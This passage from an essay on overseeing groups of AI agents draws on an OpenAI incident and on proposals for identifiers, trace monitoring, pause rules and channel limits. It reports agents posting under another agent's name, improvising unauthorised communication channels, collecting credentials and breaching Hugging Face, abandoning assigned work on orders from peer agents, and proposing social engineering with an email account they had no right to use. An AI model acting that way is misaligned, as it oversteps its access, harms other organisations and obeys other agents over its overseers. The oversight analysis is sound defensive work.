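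### Proposals for building it

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), an early proposal, considers three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. Overseers need to know which agent did what to build a view of the whole group, though these measures don't provide that view by themselves.

The OpenAI incident shows why agents need reliable identifiers. The agents chose their own names, and investigators were unsure at first whether each name always referred to the same agent. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message that it apparently hadn't verified. The organisation running the agents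 should issue the identifiers and have software check them, so that identification doesn't depend on the agents' diligence.

OpenAI's plan concentrates on monitoring and response. The company is extending trace monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine sequences of activity as well as individual actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour, and if staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they're expected to pause the work. The company is also drawing up a list of events that require escalation, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

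That rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than better detection would. It makes a pause the default, so a tired engineer no longer has to decide alone whether a message board is serious. An hour would also have been fast enough to help in July, when more than two days passed between the first message on the new board and the breach of Hugging Face. It would be far too slow for the outage team, whose column is ten minutes from deletion, so only a lock or a required approval would work for actions like that.

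Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act, and they distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules for a common environment, or agents meet on the open internet where nobody is in charge. OpenAI governed all its own agents and could have stopped them at any time, but it needed Hugging Face's help to see what they had done. On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same event separately. Any organisation whose agents can reach other organisations' systems therefore needs contacts at those organisations who can compare records quickly.

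The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* (2026) lists research that the foundation wants to fund. The list includes methods for detecting collusion from partial records, tools for tracing a failure through chains of delegation, and displays that let people explore and question a population of agents while it runs. It also includes "circuit breakers" and limits on how fast agents can act. The list suggests that the field has a long way to go. Identifiers and logs are ordinary engineering, and OpenAI has begun to deploy monitors, but making a display that renders a thousand agents understandable still requires research.

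### When better awareness helps the agents misbehave

Most practices that help agents work together also help them work together on the wrong thing. The OpenAI agents kept a shared workspace, labelled their messages, announced their plans and recorded who owned each job. Someone building the outage team would want all of these practices. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it worked.

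The group could also override its members' assignments. When agents had nearly used up their budgets, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' tasks. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but the others persuaded it that its task was already lost. This was an efficient use of resources for the group, but it meant that agents were abandoning the work OpenAI had given them because of instructions from agents that had no authority to instruct them.

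Training for teamwork may have contributed. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some learned to improvise their own channels when the tool wasn't available. In one training run that helped produce the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, became much more common.

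Still, it can help for agents to know what the others are doing. They sometimes used the same message board to restrain each other. One agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, using an email account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Without communication, agents also couldn't warn each other about a deleted column. A builder has to decide what agents need to know about each other for each job and block the rest.

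The simplest case is agents with independent tasks, like those in ExploitGym. They don't need to know about each other, so they shouldn't share any service where one agent can leave something for another to find. This is hard to ensure because agents have passed messages through services that nobody had thought of as channels. A builder can't block every such channel and should also monitor the services that agents still share.

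Agents that need to cooperate can have one official channel, which software records and checks. Any contact outside that channel then counts as a warning, whatever the agents are discussing. The builder can also keep the groups small. If 1,200 agents share a board, there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs that can communicate. If the same agents work in separate teams of four, there are 300 × 6 = 1,800 pairs, and a bad idea reaches only three other agents unless it spreads outside the team. Useful discoveries don't spread either, but a person or a separate program can pass on the ones that other teams need.

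Limits on content are more precise. The outage team's agents should all see the time of the deletion, but only the database agent needs the database password. Sharing plans is a separate decision from sharing access, and is usually much safer. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the choice of what to reveal to which agents as its own research problem, which it calls information design. For now, the builder's table of facts is a reasonable guide, since the builder can withhold from each agent anything the table doesn't assign to it.

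Restricting information won't help much if agents treat any message from a peer as an order. Their instructions should name who can change their task and make clear that other agents can't. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. Agents also need a way to report a problem to a person, which some of the OpenAI agents believed they lacked. It could be as simple as a tool that messages the engineer on duty. Agents may not use it, since so few of them thought of telling anyone. A builder can test this by leaving a harmless note from an unknown agent where the team will find it, then checking whether any agent reports it and how long the overseers take to notice.
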